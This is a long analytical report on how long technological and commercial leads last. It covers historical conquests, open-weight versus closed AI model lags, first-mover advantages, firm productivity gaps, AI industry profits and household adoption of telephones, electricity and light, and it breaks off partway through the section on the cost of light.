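The Incas began to copy the Spaniards too late to save their empire. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled in 1536, four years after Pizarro's arrival. His soldiers destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements and began to use captured horses and weapons, but they could not retake the capital.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only successes, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But other Spanish expeditions ended in disaster, so better weapons did not guarantee that a small force would succeed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, four of whom survived.

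### What made leads last

How long a lead lasts depends on the follower as well as the technology. Cotton spinning reached the United States within two decades because Samuel Slater and other experienced British workers moved there, spoke the same language and found merchants with money to invest. The same technology took more than a century to reach Japan, which had cut itself off from most foreign trade and at first had neither the machines nor the books.

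China's record shows that how long a lead lasts also depends on the technology. Within a few decades, China became the dominant supplier of small drones, made good copies of precision-guided weapons and struggled to build a stealth fighter. It could use its spies and factories for all three. The fighter took longest because it had the most parts that had to work together and relied more on knowledge gained from testing and experience. This supports Gilli and Gilli's argument better than their own comparison between countries a century apart.

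Secrecy by itself did not protect the leaders for long. British law failed to stop Samuel Slater from taking his knowledge of textile machinery to America, and American security failed to stop Klaus Fuchs from passing atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union. The need for plutonium, precise machine tools or experienced engineers delayed followers more, because they could not get these just by stealing a drawing. Modern controls on exports of chips and chipmaking machines rely on the same difficulty.

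AI fits this pattern only in part. A stolen fighter design may take decades to turn into a working aircraft, but a thief with enough chips could use a stolen AI model at once. To build the next model, however, the thief would need chips, data and people with experience training models.

### What a few famous cases cannot show

These cases cannot show how long a typical lead lasts. Historians write about the atomic bomb and the fall of the Aztecs because they were extraordinary, and write less about the many technologies that several countries developed at about the same time. The political scientist Stephen Biddle, whom Scharre cites, found that in land wars between 1956 and 1992 the gap in military technology between the two sides averaged less than three years. But that figure covers only countries that fought each other, and a much weaker country may avoid war.

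How long a follower took also depended on how badly it wanted to catch up. The Soviet Union, for example, wanted the atomic bomb far more than it wanted aircraft carriers. Nobody can estimate from three conquests the probability that the next attempt will succeed, because we don't know how many small groups with a modest advantage were destroyed before they could use it.

*Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to identify 54,079 innovations in Wikipedia articles and record where and when each one began. It does not measure how long each lead lasted, but it finds that for the past three centuries, one or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's people have produced half of its innovations. The lead passed slowly from Britain to the United States.

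Even so, other countries tended to grow faster after the leader had innovated more. Australia, Canada and Belgium became rich without inventing much per person. In the model that Buera and colleagues fitted to 63 countries, barriers to adopting foreign technology accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the variation in output per person by 1900. A state could therefore remain the world's main inventor for generations while other countries gained much from its inventions.

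The growth figures do not prove that the leader's inventions caused other countries to grow, since an upswing in the world economy might have encouraged both the inventions and the growth. Wikipedia also has few articles about inventions that stayed secret, and the dataset ends in 1999, before the current AI competition began.

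## How far followers are behind in AI

On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable AI model was about three months behind the best one on sale. Researchers can date lags in AI this closely because developers release new models every few weeks and testers run them on the same benchmarks. Most measurements compare *closed* models, which customers can use only over the internet, with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training.

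### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index designed to compare models over time. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. By then the best closed model scored 368, and nobody knows how long an open model will take to reach that.

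Open models fall another day behind every day until a better one appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it.

| Open-weight model | Released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

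American companies make the strongest models but keep them closed, so Ergo's long lag does not mean that American developers are behind.

The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. For each day, including those between releases, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It then averages the gaps between the two dates. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous to open models. If the open model's own score has to be higher, the lag is six months.

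Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measures the lag by the length of tasks that models can complete. The research group METR estimates how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and put open models about 4.4 months behind. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, which could bias its estimate, but the figure is close to Epoch's. Its trends also show task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those trends continued, the gap would close within a year, but Epoch's finding that the lag grew slightly is a reason not to rely on that projection.

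Open models are further behind at some kinds of work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the open model GLM-5.2 in mid-2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models had gained ground at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking in October 2026, and about 7 months in judging photographs of furniture assembly.

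The lag between states has been somewhat longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

### Models that run at home

Few households could run Ergo. It has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up almost 600 gigabytes (GB) even in compressed form.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The card, an RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory and cost under $2,500, not counting the rest of the computer. With each parameter compressed to about half a byte, it can hold a model of up to 40 billion parameters, with some memory left for the text the model is working on. The lag was 6.3 months on a combined index and about 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, but 12.4 months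 in a ranking based on which answers people preferred.

Newer scores from Epoch AI allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, so it fits on the same card. It came out in April 2026 and scored 145.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025, so the lag is about a year. Given the score's margin of error, it could be between 8 and 16 months.

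A more expensive machine shortens the wait. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that runs on the top MacBook Pro, which has 128 GB of memory and costs several thousand dollars. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on another index rose from 10 to 47, although the laptop's maximum memory didn't change. The model that scored 47 was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which someone had compressed to 81 GB. A July 2026 version scored 154.4 on Epoch's index, just under eight months after a closed model first reached that score. The laptop is also that far behind if the July version is the same size and compression does little harm.

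| Machine | Memory | Price | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 card | 32 GB | Under $2,500 | Best of August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| One RTX 5090 card | 32 GB | Under $2,500 (2025) | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, April 2026 | About 12 months |
| Top MacBook Pro | 128 GB | Several thousand dollars | DeepSeek V4 Flash, July 2026 | About 8 months |

The wait could get longer for households that run models on their own hardware. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 graphics card would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was 3.4 months older. If both are right, households with this card will get the closed models' level of March 2026 nearly two years late.

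### How followers catch up

AI companies learn from one another's papers, products and staff. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI's release of o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, showed rivals, among other things, that such a model was possible, and several built their own within months.

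Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. But the leaders recruit from followers too, and they pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

A follower can also send a leader's model a large number of questions and train its own model to produce similar answers, a method often called *distillation*. When researchers distilled DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science, not far below R1's 71.5%. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34%, when guessing would give about 25%.

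DeepSeek-R1's abilities can be passed on to another model with about 4 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) reports that American companies want the government to regulate this practice. Epoch guesses that training on another model's answers cuts the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. Followers probably still have to do their own trial-and-error training, through which models learn much of their reasoning.

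Training also gets cheaper for everyone. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that better techniques and data cut the cost of developing a model of a given quality by about two-thirds each year. DeepSeek trained V3 with a tenth of the computing power Meta had used for Llama 3, and V3 was the better model.

Once a company publishes its model's weights, other followers can build on them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from full open source, which also includes the training data and code. Without those, other companies can adapt a model but can't easily rebuild it. Some licences also set conditions, such as Kimi K3's, which requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once they pass a $20 million revenue threshold. That condition doesn't affect households.

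The open-weight lag depends on business decisions as well as on ability. A company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, but it can stop publishing new ones. Meta seemed to be giving up open weights in early 2026, but then released an open version of its Muse Spark model.

### What computing power explains

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Developers use much of their computing power to try out ideas rather than to train the final model. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend more on experiments than on final training, so copying has not spared them the cost of experimenting.

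A rough calculation shows how a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could be only months behind. Suppose that training on the leader's answers reduces the computing power it needs by a factor s, and that each year its computing power grows by a factor c while training becomes e times cheaper. Then

years to match the leader's present model = ln(10 / s) / ln(c × e).

With e at 3 and no other help (s and c both 1), the follower needs 2.1 years. If its computing power also grows fourfold a year, the rate at which Anthropic's spending has grown, it needs 11 months. If training on the leader's answers then cuts the computing power it needs by a factor of three, the time falls to just under six months, the same as Epoch's stricter estimate of the lag. The match is partly luck, because the threefold saving is a guess. But more efficient training alone is clearly too slow to explain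 the measured lags.

By the same formula, the lag would grow from six months to about two years if the leader cut off access to its answers and the follower could not get more chips. American export controls already limit China's chip supply, although Chinese companies also smuggle chips and rent them abroad. Epoch thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, and might widen if the leaders' own AI speeds up their research.

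The measured lags also help test the formal models from an earlier section. In Gan's model, where copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, a steady lag of four to six months implies a share of 15 to 22% if the follower's own research moves at a tenth of the leader's speed, and 8 to 12% if it moves at half the leader's speed. Gan's assumption of 10.6% is therefore plausible. The fastest copying rate in Sytsma's simulations, 0.30 a year, is only 2.5% a month, which looks far too slow for AI models. That rate may be less wrong for Sytsma's technology gap as a whole, because the gap includes production methods that rivals can't download.

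### The same lag can mean a larger gap

The formula from the first section turns a lag and a doubling time into a capability ratio. With Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months and its doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models,

2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74,

so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If a closed model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks, the open one does so on tasks of about 7 hours.

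| Task length doubles every | Ratio with a 4.4-month lag | Lag that would keep the ratio at 1.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 months | 1.5 | 6.2 months |
| 5.5 months | 1.74 | 4.4 months |
| 2 months | 4.6 | 1.6 months |
| 1 month | 21 | 0.8 months |

The top row is roughly the pace before October 2024, when Epoch AI found that growth in METR's task lengths became 40% faster. The bottom rows use the first section's doubling times for AI taking over AI research. In the last row, followers would have to catch up within about three and a half weeks, less time than a large training run takes, to keep the gap at today's size.

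Epoch's index already shows some of this effect. The best models gained 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and have gained 14 points a year since. A follower six months behind would have trailed by 3 points at the old pace and trails by 7 at the new one, which is close to the average gap of 8 points that Epoch measured directly in 2026.

### What the measures miss

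All these comparisons leave out models that companies use internally but have not released, so the leaders are probably further ahead than the published lags suggest. A later section discusses these unreleased models.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't practise on. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind on Raschka's measure, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that no one used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, released in 2026, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. But Claude Fable 5 still led Kimi K3 by 92 points in a chess-style rating of professional work, so it should win about 63% of direct comparisons.

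A small difference in benchmark scores can become a large difference in success on long tasks. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* reports that Qwen 3.6 27B, which is small enough for a home computer, solved 77.2% of the problems in a software benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6%. Qwen failed twice as often. If a job consisted of ten such problems in a row and one failure ruined it, Opus would finish 30% of jobs and Qwen 8%. Real agents can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the difference for a model that checks its work well.

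Benchmarks usually test one copy of a model on a fixed budget, but what a model can do also depends on how much computing the user can afford. In a study of hacking reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. A laptop producing 50 tokens a second would need more than two days to write ten million tokens, although much of the budget goes on reading, which is faster. A company with a data centre can run thousands of copies at once.

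Developers who use open models notice the shortage of computing power more than any lack of ability in the models. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of computing or infrastructure as a challenge, and 17% said the models were not good enough. Renting computing power does not fully solve the problem, because demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A follower may therefore have a model as good as the leader's was three months ago, but not enough chips to run it on the same scale.

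## Whether leading firms keep their lead over other firms

A leading firm and a rival that has caught up with its technology both need factories, sales staff and customers before they can earn anything from the technology. The economist David Teece used this point to explain why some inventors grow rich and others go out of business.

### Who profits when an invention is easy to copy

Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, calls these other necessities *complementary assets*. Some are generic, like the equipment for making running shoes, and many suppliers offer them. Others are specialised, like the repair shops Mazda needed for its rotary engine, and take time and money to build. An inventor whose product is hard to copy usually has time to acquire them. If the product is easy to copy, most of the profit may go to a firm that already has them.

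| | Complementary assets easy to get | Complementary assets scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to copy | The inventor can license the invention and profit (Universal Oil Products' refining processes) | The inventor has time to build or buy them |
| Easy to copy | Many rivals enter and buyers gain (Dow's rigid foam) | Whoever holds them profits (EMI's scanner) |

EMI, a British records and electronics company, invented the CAT scanner, which shows cross-sections of the body, and began selling it in the United States in 1973. The machine was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed training and servicing that EMI could not easily provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and could take the scanner apart and copy its main features. EMI was also unlucky that new American rules in 1977 made hospitals seek approval for such expensive purchases.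 It had lost the lead by 1978 and left the business soon afterwards. In 1979 the company had to accept a takeover, the same year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention.

IBM, by contrast, entered the personal computer market in 1981, years after the first personal computers, with a machine that contained nothing especially advanced. But business customers and software companies trusted IBM's name, and it had shipped more than 500,000 machines by the end of 1984. Teece thought IBM might have overtaken Apple for good.

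IBM did not keep its lead in personal computers, and the reason fits Teece's own theory. IBM got its operating system from Microsoft and its processor from Intel, and both companies could sell to other manufacturers. Once those manufacturers made compatible machines, IBM's name was worth less, and much of the industry's profit went to Microsoft and Intel. IBM sold its personal computer business in 2005.

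*Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy* (Teece, 2018) adds that pioneers of general-purpose technologies typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value, because most of the uses are in industries other than their own. This fits Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2.2%. Teece noted even then that much deep-learning software was free, so companies needed good data and a distinctive product to profit from it.

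### What being first is worth

A pioneer can protect its technology, take the best locations or suppliers, and win customers who would find it costly to switch. It may also benefit from network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. But according to *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988), followers can benefit from the pioneer's investments, wait until there is less uncertainty, enter with a newer technology, and exploit the pioneer's reluctance to change.

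Pioneers tend to have larger market shares. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012), a review of the evidence, reports that even among money market funds, which are easy to imitate, first movers held 29.2% of the market on average, second movers 19.2% and third movers 5.7%. Pioneers' advantage in profits is less reliable. One large study found that they earned more than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that, because the pioneers had higher costs.

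Many of these results leave out pioneers that failed. A historical study of 36 product categories found that 47% of pioneers had failed. If 53 of 100 pioneers survive with an average market share of 30%, the average for all 100 is only 16%, but a researcher who works from a list of existing companies will find an average of 30%. The 47% figure is open to dispute because it depends on how broadly one defines a market. The study counted Xerox as a follower in copiers, while Lieberman and Montgomery regard it as the pioneer of plain-paper copiers.

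Rapid technical change can end a lead or help the leader renew it. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes European mobile phone companies that pioneered second-generation networks but lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Samsung, however, led through several generations of memory chips. It earned high profits at the start of each generation, when it had few competitors, and spent them on the next. Lieberman now thinks that first movers on balance "don't do well", though a small start-up may have no better option than to go first.

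### The gap between the most productive firms and the rest

*The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019) examined whether leads have recently become more durable, which averages over a century of products cannot show. It used company accounts from 24 OECD countries for 1997 to 2014. In each industry and year, it compared the most productive 5% of firms across all these countries with the rest. The top firms produced three to four times as much per worker, and the ratio was growing.

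| 2001 to 2013 | Productivity growth per year, top 5% | Productivity growth per year, other firms | Increase in the ratio over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8% | 0.6% | 30% |
| Services | 3.6% | 0.4% | 47% |

The top 5% are not the same firms each year, so a widening gap between the groups does not prove that any particular firm kept its lead. Andrews and colleagues therefore measured how many of the top firms had also been in the top group a year earlier. In services, this share rose from 48.3% in 2001–2003 to 55.2% in 2011–2013. Leading firms had become harder to displace, but almost half of the group was still new each year. Some of this turnover is probably noise, since one good year can put a firm in the top 5%.

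The rate at which other firms closed their gap with the leaders also fell by almost 30% between the late 1990s and 2010–2014, so a gap would take about 40% longer to halve.

A firm that raises its prices looks more productive in such data, because the accounts record sales in money. Andrews and colleagues therefore estimated each firm's markup over its costs. They concluded that growing market power explained less than a third of the divergence in services, but they had no data on the prices firms charged. The data also leave out most firms with fewer than 20 workers, and in the United States mainly cover publicly listed companies.

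Regulation may have helped widen the gap, which grew more in service industries where governments had done less to open markets to competition. If five such industries had opened up as quickly as telecommunications did, about 40% of the increase might not have happened. The OECD's *The best versus the rest*, another version of the study, puts the share at up to 50%. The link could also arise because weak firms lobbied to keep the rules that protected them. Andrews and colleagues tried to rule this out by using reforms in other countries to predict reforms in each country, and they still found the link.

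In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argue that American markets became more concentrated and new firms rarer mainly because knowledge spread more slowly from leading firms to their followers. In their model, two firms compete in each industry, and the follower can catch up through its own research or by learning from the leader. If learning from the leader becomes harder, leaders get further ahead. Followers then have less reason to do research, and leaders face less pressure to do it. Slower diffusion of knowledge explained the changes better than the three other causes they tested, which were lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies and higher costs of starting a firm.

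Akcigit and Ates inferred the slowdown mainly from its effects, so they could be wrong if something else had similar effects. Andrews and colleagues mention a rival theory in which very low interest rates encourage leaders to invest more than followers do. Akcigit and Ates also have more direct evidence: patents became increasingly concentrated among the firms that already held the most.

This seems to contradict Agarwal and Gort's finding that competitors now enter new markets much sooner than they did a century ago, but both could be true if a few strong rivals copy a leader quickly while most firms never do. *Laggard firms, technology diffusion and its structural and policy determinants* finds that the least productive 40% of firms catch up more slowly in industries that rely heavily on digital technology and skilled workers. Young firms in this group catch up faster than old ones.

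More recent figures suggest that the gap has not closed. According to the OECD (2026), small and medium-sized firms were 65% as productive as large ones in 2024, and the difference had grown since 2013 in most countries with data. Firm size is a poor proxy for being a leader, though, because about 95% of the variation in productivity within an industry is between firms of similar size. *Rewiring Europe* (2026) reports that productivity growth among the world's best firms has stayed fairly strong and may have sped up because of AI, while the best firms in European countries have lagged.

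### How the jobs spread

Workers can gain from a new technology even if the leading firms stay ahead. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2025), Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues searched patents, companies' calls with investors and job advertisements for phrases connected with new technologies. They found that 56% of the most economically important technologies came from Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor of the United States. As each technology matured, jobs that used it appeared in more places, and more of them went to people with less education.

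By one estimate, the jobs created by a new technology take around 50 years to spread fully, much longer than a patent lasts. The best-paid specialist jobs spread most slowly, and the places that pioneered the technology keep many of its most skilled jobs for decades. A household far from Silicon Valley may therefore get work from a new technology long before its town helps design the next one.

### Who earns the profits in AI

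AI reaches users through several industries, and a company can be strong in one and weak in another. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, find a good deal of concentration in chips, models and the channels through which applications reach customers.

Nvidia dominates advanced chips. In the three months to October 2025, it reported a net profit of $31.9 billion, or 56% of its $57 billion revenue. But its largest customers are trying to depend on it less. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, reports that Microsoft's next chip, the Maia 300, is due in 2027, and that Microsoft says the chip will produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than leading systems.

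Results in cloud computing differ between established firms and newer ones that borrow heavily. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $11.4 billion on sales of $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025. CoreWeave is a newer company that has borrowed heavily to rent out AI chips. The yield on some of its bonds rose above 15% in October 2026, which means investors wanted a very high return for lending to it. Electricity can be as scarce as chips. Nscale, which planned a large data centre near London, reportedly learned that it might have to wait until the 2030s for a grid connection, and it lost Microsoft as the main tenant.

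The companies that make the best models have fast-growing revenue but little profit so far. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but that it made an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. It had led investors to expect better. Patience reported in October that Anthropic had told them of an 11% operating margin, though this was an "adjusted" figure that left out some costs. Two customers provided around a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, which puts them in a strong position to bargain.

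In Teece's terms, Anthropic has an invention that rivals can partly copy, and it has to buy scarce complementary assets from others. Part of what its customers pay therefore goes to the owners of data centres and chips. One quarter is weak evidence about the long run, because Anthropic made an operating profit in the previous quarter and is spending heavily to grow.

### How free models limit prices

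The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, as the previous section described. Patience argues that they "don't need to win market share to set the price", because customers can threaten to switch to them. If several companies compete to run an open model, they will charge roughly what it costs them, and a closed model can then cost at most

highest price = price of the open model + extra value of the closed model.

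Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer if a closed model does it, and $8 if an open model does it, because the open model fails more often. If the open model costs $1, the developer of the closed one can charge up to $3. If the open model improves until its work is worth $9.50, the limit falls to $1.50, even though the closed model is as good as before.

The evidence that this already holds prices down is mostly indirect. Meta, which sells a frontier model called Muse Wonder, released the weights of another model three days after launching it, and Patience thinks the free model will be good enough for many of the buyers Meta needs. Microsoft has a small model that routes each request to another model, and tools like this make it easier to switch between models. But Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year when good open models were available, so clearly many customers thought the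 better model was worth paying for.

Whether a leading firm keeps its lead in AI applications depends heavily on who chooses the model. Google's new Gemini agent chooses between Google's model and Anthropic's for each job, based on quality and cost. Anthropic can sell through the agent, but Google keeps the relationship with the customer, much as Microsoft did with people who bought other companies' computers. Outsiders can't easily tell who profits, because Google and Microsoft do not report their earnings from AI applications separately.

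### If one supplier dominated

Athey and Scott Morton model what would happen to other firms if a single foreign company supplied AI. It can charge for each use, which raises its customers' costs and prices, or charge a fixed fee for access, which keeps some firms out of the market altogether. In their model,

number of firms = total spending on the industry / (σ × (F + φ)),

where σ measures how readily buyers switch between products, F is what every firm must pay to enter the industry, and φ is the AI supplier's access fee. If buyers spend $1 billion, σ is 5 and F is $1 million, there is room for 200 firms. An access fee of $1 million cuts that to 100. A government that limits only one of the two charges achieves little, because the supplier raises the other.

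Displaced workers may earn less when firms adopt AI, and then pay more for what those firms sell if the supplier later raises the price of AI. In the simpler versions of the model, as in Jackson and Kanik's, a higher AI price usually helps these workers, but it can hurt them if AI is so cheap that firms use it to replace both skilled and unskilled workers.

These results depend on having a single supplier whose profits leave the country. Today several companies sell frontier AI models and anyone can run an open one, so the economic model describes a danger for countries that import AI, not the present market.

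### Whether know-how spreads between firms

When AI workers change jobs, their new employers benefit from their old employers' investment in AI. Wang, Feng and Sun (*AI Spillover is Different*, 2025) tracked these moves among more than 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023, using over 460 million job records. They estimated how much each company's output depended on its own capital and labour and on the AI investments of the companies it hired from. After adjusting for the number of workers involved, the benefit was two to three times as large as that from investment in ordinary information technology.

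Most of the benefit came from hiring people who had worked in firms with few layers of management and a habit of constant experiment. People from other firms brought little benefit. Wang and colleagues think that workers in experimental firms learn how to fit AI to a real business, while those in large hierarchies often learn only their own part of the job. Well-run companies may be better at attracting such people, which would exaggerate the effect. But the results held up when Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly states enforce agreements not to join a competitor.

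Patents suggest that AI knowledge spreads differently in the two leading countries, the United States and China. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, identified about 877,000 American and 652,000 Chinese AI patents. A small group of large companies, including IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, dominates American AI patenting, and other academic institutions make most of the citations to American universities' patents. Chinese patents are spread more widely among private firms, state-owned companies and universities, and Chinese private firms cite state-owned companies and universities more often than they cite one another. Patents don't capture the large amount of AI knowledge that companies keep secret or publish freely.

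### Where AI workers go

If know-how moves with people, a company that hires most of the experts could keep others from catching up. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, tracked job changes in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of firms that hired the most AI workers from other firms made 55.8% of such hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The equivalent share for other workers was higher, at about 83% throughout, so AI hiring was becoming more like hiring in the rest of the labour market.

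Past success in hiring also helped firms more when they recruited AI workers than when they recruited others. Li and colleagues estimate that an American firm that had hired ten times as many AI workers as another would attract about 11 times as many new ones (10^1.046). For other workers, the multiple was about nine (10^0.965). In Southeast Asia, the multiple for AI workers was 17.

Yet the firms at the centre of this market changed often. Li and colleagues ranked firms by their position in the network of AI workers' job moves. In the United States, 72.6% of firms in the top tenth stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers. At those rates, a fifth of the leading firms in AI would stay in the top tenth for five years in a row, compared with three-fifths of the others. Some of the difference is probably because there are far fewer AI workers,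 so a few hires can change a firm's rank.

The data stop in 2022, before the boom that followed ChatGPT. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered leading researchers between $200 million and $500 million each, and in October of that year it cut more than 600 jobs from its AI division. A year later it released Muse Wonder, which Patience calls its first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nobody outside Meta can say how much the recruits contributed, but Meta had joined the leaders, and few other firms could have afforded such offers.

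## What households gained from earlier technologies, and what they are getting from AI

A family choosing an AI subscription has little reason to care which company is ahead, as long as the product works and the price is low. It will care more about whether AI raises or lowers its pay, and whether it owns shares in any of the companies that profit. Families have often got a useful new product long before it raised their wages or added to their savings.

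### How long homes waited

The telephone took 66 years to spread from about 10% to 90% of American households, according to Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019). The World Economic Forum (2018) explains that companies first had to build massive infrastructure. Early customers also had few people to call.

Refrigerators spread faster, from 8% of households to 44% in the 1930s, during the Great Depression, according to Clemson University's *The Industrial Revolution of the Home*. P2P Foundation's *Technology Adoption Statistics Show Acceleration over Time* gives only rough figures for the internet and the final stage of electrification, because it starts counting at different adoption levels for different products.

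| Technology | Share of American households | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | About 10% to 90% | 66 years |
| Electricity | 35% to 68% | 9 years (1920 to 1929) |
| Electricity | 68% to nearly all | 27 years (1929 to 1956) |
| Refrigerator | 8% to 44% | About 10 years (the 1930s) |
| Internet | 10% to 88% | 23 years (to 2016) |

Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024) argues against the common conclusion from such figures that new products spread ever faster. Its counterexample is the personal computer, which took nine years to go from 10% to 25% of American households and another 15 to reach 75%. Television had taken four years to go from 10% to 25% and another five to reach 75%. On this account, products spread slowly at the start of a wave of technology and quickly near its end, because later products can use the wires, standards and habits that earlier ones created.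 Mobile phones, for example, could call every landline from the first day.

Fast adoption doesn't mean a product is useful. The electric carving knife reached a third of American households in about seven years, and the electric blender took three times as long. But far more homes have a blender today, because many people tried the knife and gave it up.

### Why farms had to wait for electricity

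In 1920, 35% of American homes had electricity but only 2% of farms did. By 1929 the figures were 68% and 9%, according to Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*. Electricity took more than 30 years to reach farms after cities got it, according to Anthropic's September 2025 report on AI adoption.

Farmers had to wait for electricity because they lived far apart. If a mile of power line costs $1,500, that is $30 per customer on a street with 50 homes to the mile. On a country road with three farms to the mile, it is $500 per customer, which a power company might never earn back.

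The federal government ended the delay. President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to bring electricity to rural households, as Oregon History Project's *Woman Irons in Electrified Kitchen, c. 1940* describes. The agency lent money at low interest, mostly to farmer-owned cooperatives, which built the lines that private companies had thought unprofitable. About one farm in ten had electricity when the programme began, and about nine in ten had it by the mid-1950s.

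Competition had done little for farm households because the companies had nothing to gain from serving them. Farmers got electricity partly because they were citizens and the government wanted their votes.

### The price of light

Access matters less if people can't afford to use what they have. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how the economist William Nordhaus tried in the 1990s to measure how much cheaper light had become since prehistoric times. He burned 9 kg of wood and recorded the firelight with a light meter, then burned sesame oil in a Roman lamp and measured that light too.

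Nordhaus wanted to compare the light itself, not the price of lamps or candles, so he counted in lumen-hours. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, and 1,000 lumen-hours is the light of one candle burning for 77 hours. He then worked out how long a person had to work to get that much light:

hours of work = price of 1,000 lumen-hours / hourly wage.

Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives his results.

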